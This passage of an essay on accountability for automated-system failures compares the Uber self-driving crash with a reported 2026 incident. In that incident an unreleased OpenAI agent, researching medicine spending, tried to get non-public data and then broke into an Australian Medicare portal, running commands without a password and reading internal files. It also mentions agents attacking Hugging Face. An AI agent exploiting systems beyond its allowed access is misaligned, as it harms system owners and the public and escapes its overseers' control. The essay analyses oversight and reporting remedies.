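The argument against blaming Vasquez is that Uber had created a job in which this kind of failure was predictable. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in her situation. Elish, who wrote before Vasquez was charged, doubted that the role was appropriate, since people are known to be bad at taking over from automation in an emergency. If many safety drivers would eventually stop paying attention, a second driver or a system that detected inattention could have made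 all the cars safer, whereas replacing Vasquez with a more conscientious person would have made one car safer for a while.

These arguments are compatible because Vasquez and Uber can both be fully responsible, Vasquez for watching a video and Uber for having no good safeguard against drivers doing so. The term "moral crumple zone" fits her conduct badly, because she had more control than Elish's definition suggests, but it fits the aftermath better. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault and left open the possibility of charges against Vasquez, who was eventually the only one convicted.

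### An AI agent without a driver

No individual was in a similar position in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and had asked it to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then tried a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, read internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

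OpenAI discovered the breach in a review of old agent runs that it began after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. Documents that the Australian government released in November show how long it took for the news to reach the prime minister's office:

| Period | Length | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach |
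| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew, but had not told the government |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia, which runs the portal, had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office did not know |

(Some reports date the breach to 18 June, perhaps because of the time difference. OpenAI may also have known slightly before 12 August, the date by which it had documented the breach.)

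OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for security tip-offs from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff spent the next few days confirming the vulnerability and took the portal offline on 15 September. The government was also slow to tell the public. On 18 September the agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach later that month.

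OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and had learned that it was better to share partial information early. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said its staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter to discuss with other technical staff. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't written to it.

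That last admission shows the limits of the hearing as a form of accountability. Parliament could question OpenAI and judge its answers only because the company had reported itself. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic acknowledged that they could currently decide whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

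Blame fell on the company, as Elish's account would predict, since the breach came to light slowly and there was no operator to be filmed looking away. But the problem of many hands remained. In his evidence, Kwon explained how "people" at OpenAI had thought about the breach, but he did not identify who had decided to let the model use the internet with so little monitoring, or who had waited to write the email. He also advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. This is sensible, since the portal was an outdated system, but it would be unfair to mainly blame its administrators for what someone else's agent did.

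The legal consequences have been small so far. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but didn't publish the review. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would create an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines.

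### Matching responsibility to authority

One remedy for misplaced blame is to hold people responsible only for what they can change. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. Under this rule, Uber could have held Vasquez responsible for watching the road, but the managers who removed the second driver would have been responsible for the risk of leaving her alone.

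Formal authority can make the problem worse, though. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. Elish points out that this rule stayed the same for decades while computers took over more of the flying. An employer could give a radiologist the right to overrule the CT tool without reducing her caseload. She would be easier to blame but no better able to catch errors. The same is true of a user who can stop an AI agent at any time but can't follow what it is doing.

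### Duties on companies

Lawmakers can also impose duties on the organisations that build and use a system, as Article 26 of the AI Act does for deployers. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, require companies testing self-driving cars to submit safety self-assessments, and NHTSA (2020) acknowledged the recommendation. This would have forced Uber to explain how it planned to keep a lone driver attentive. But a company assessing itself may be too optimistic, as Uber was about how hard the driver's job would be. Certifying the driver and the software together, as Elish's argument suggests, would be a stricter test.

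Australia's review proposed going further with a "failure to prevent" offence. A company that develops an AI model could commit a crime if the model does harm and the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This would largely avoid the problem of many hands, because prosecutors would not need to find the employee who made the decisive mistake. But if naming an overseer counted as a reasonable step, companies would have a reason to create moral crumple zones. A court could prevent this by asking for evidence that the overseer was able to catch the failures. Because the proposal is aimed at developers, it might also not cover a hospital or employer that misuses someone else's system.

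### Incident records and reporting deadlines

Investigators can only examine a company's decisions if someone has recorded them. The Uber car had one camera facing the road and another facing the driver, and television stations repeatedly showed footage from both. There was no such footage of the decision to remove the second driver. Passi and Singh want deployers to obtain logs. To correct misplaced blame, those logs would have to cover more than the operator's last few seconds and come with records of staffing decisions, earlier warnings and changes to the software's settings.

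Reporting deadlines have a limited effect because they start only when a company notices a breach. If the law had given OpenAI three days to notify the Australian government after documenting the breach, the government would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But the deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, before OpenAI noticed the breach. OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and Kwon said this had enabled it to alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. A reporting law that doesn't also require monitoring could give companies a reason not to look for breaches.

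### Protecting people who stop a system

An overseer who wrongly stops a system causes a visible delay that her manager can trace to her, whereas if she lets a wrong output pass, often nobody finds out. She therefore has a reason to stay quiet even when she suspects an error. The protection from reprisals that the EDPS recommends does little to remove that reason if it covers only overrides that turn out to be right.

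In the earlier example of an AI system that is wrong 1% of the time, an overseer with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2% overrules 26 of 1,000 outputs, and 20 of those 26 were correct. If her employer reprimanded her for every mistaken override, it would reprimand her for more than three quarters of her overrides. She would soon learn to overrule less, and would then catch fewer real errors. If a missed error does far more harm than a brief delay, the employer should protect anyone who stops the system for an honest and plausible reason, even if she was wrong. It must still be able to discipline someone who overrides at random, so it needs to know why the overseer intervened and what she could see at the time.
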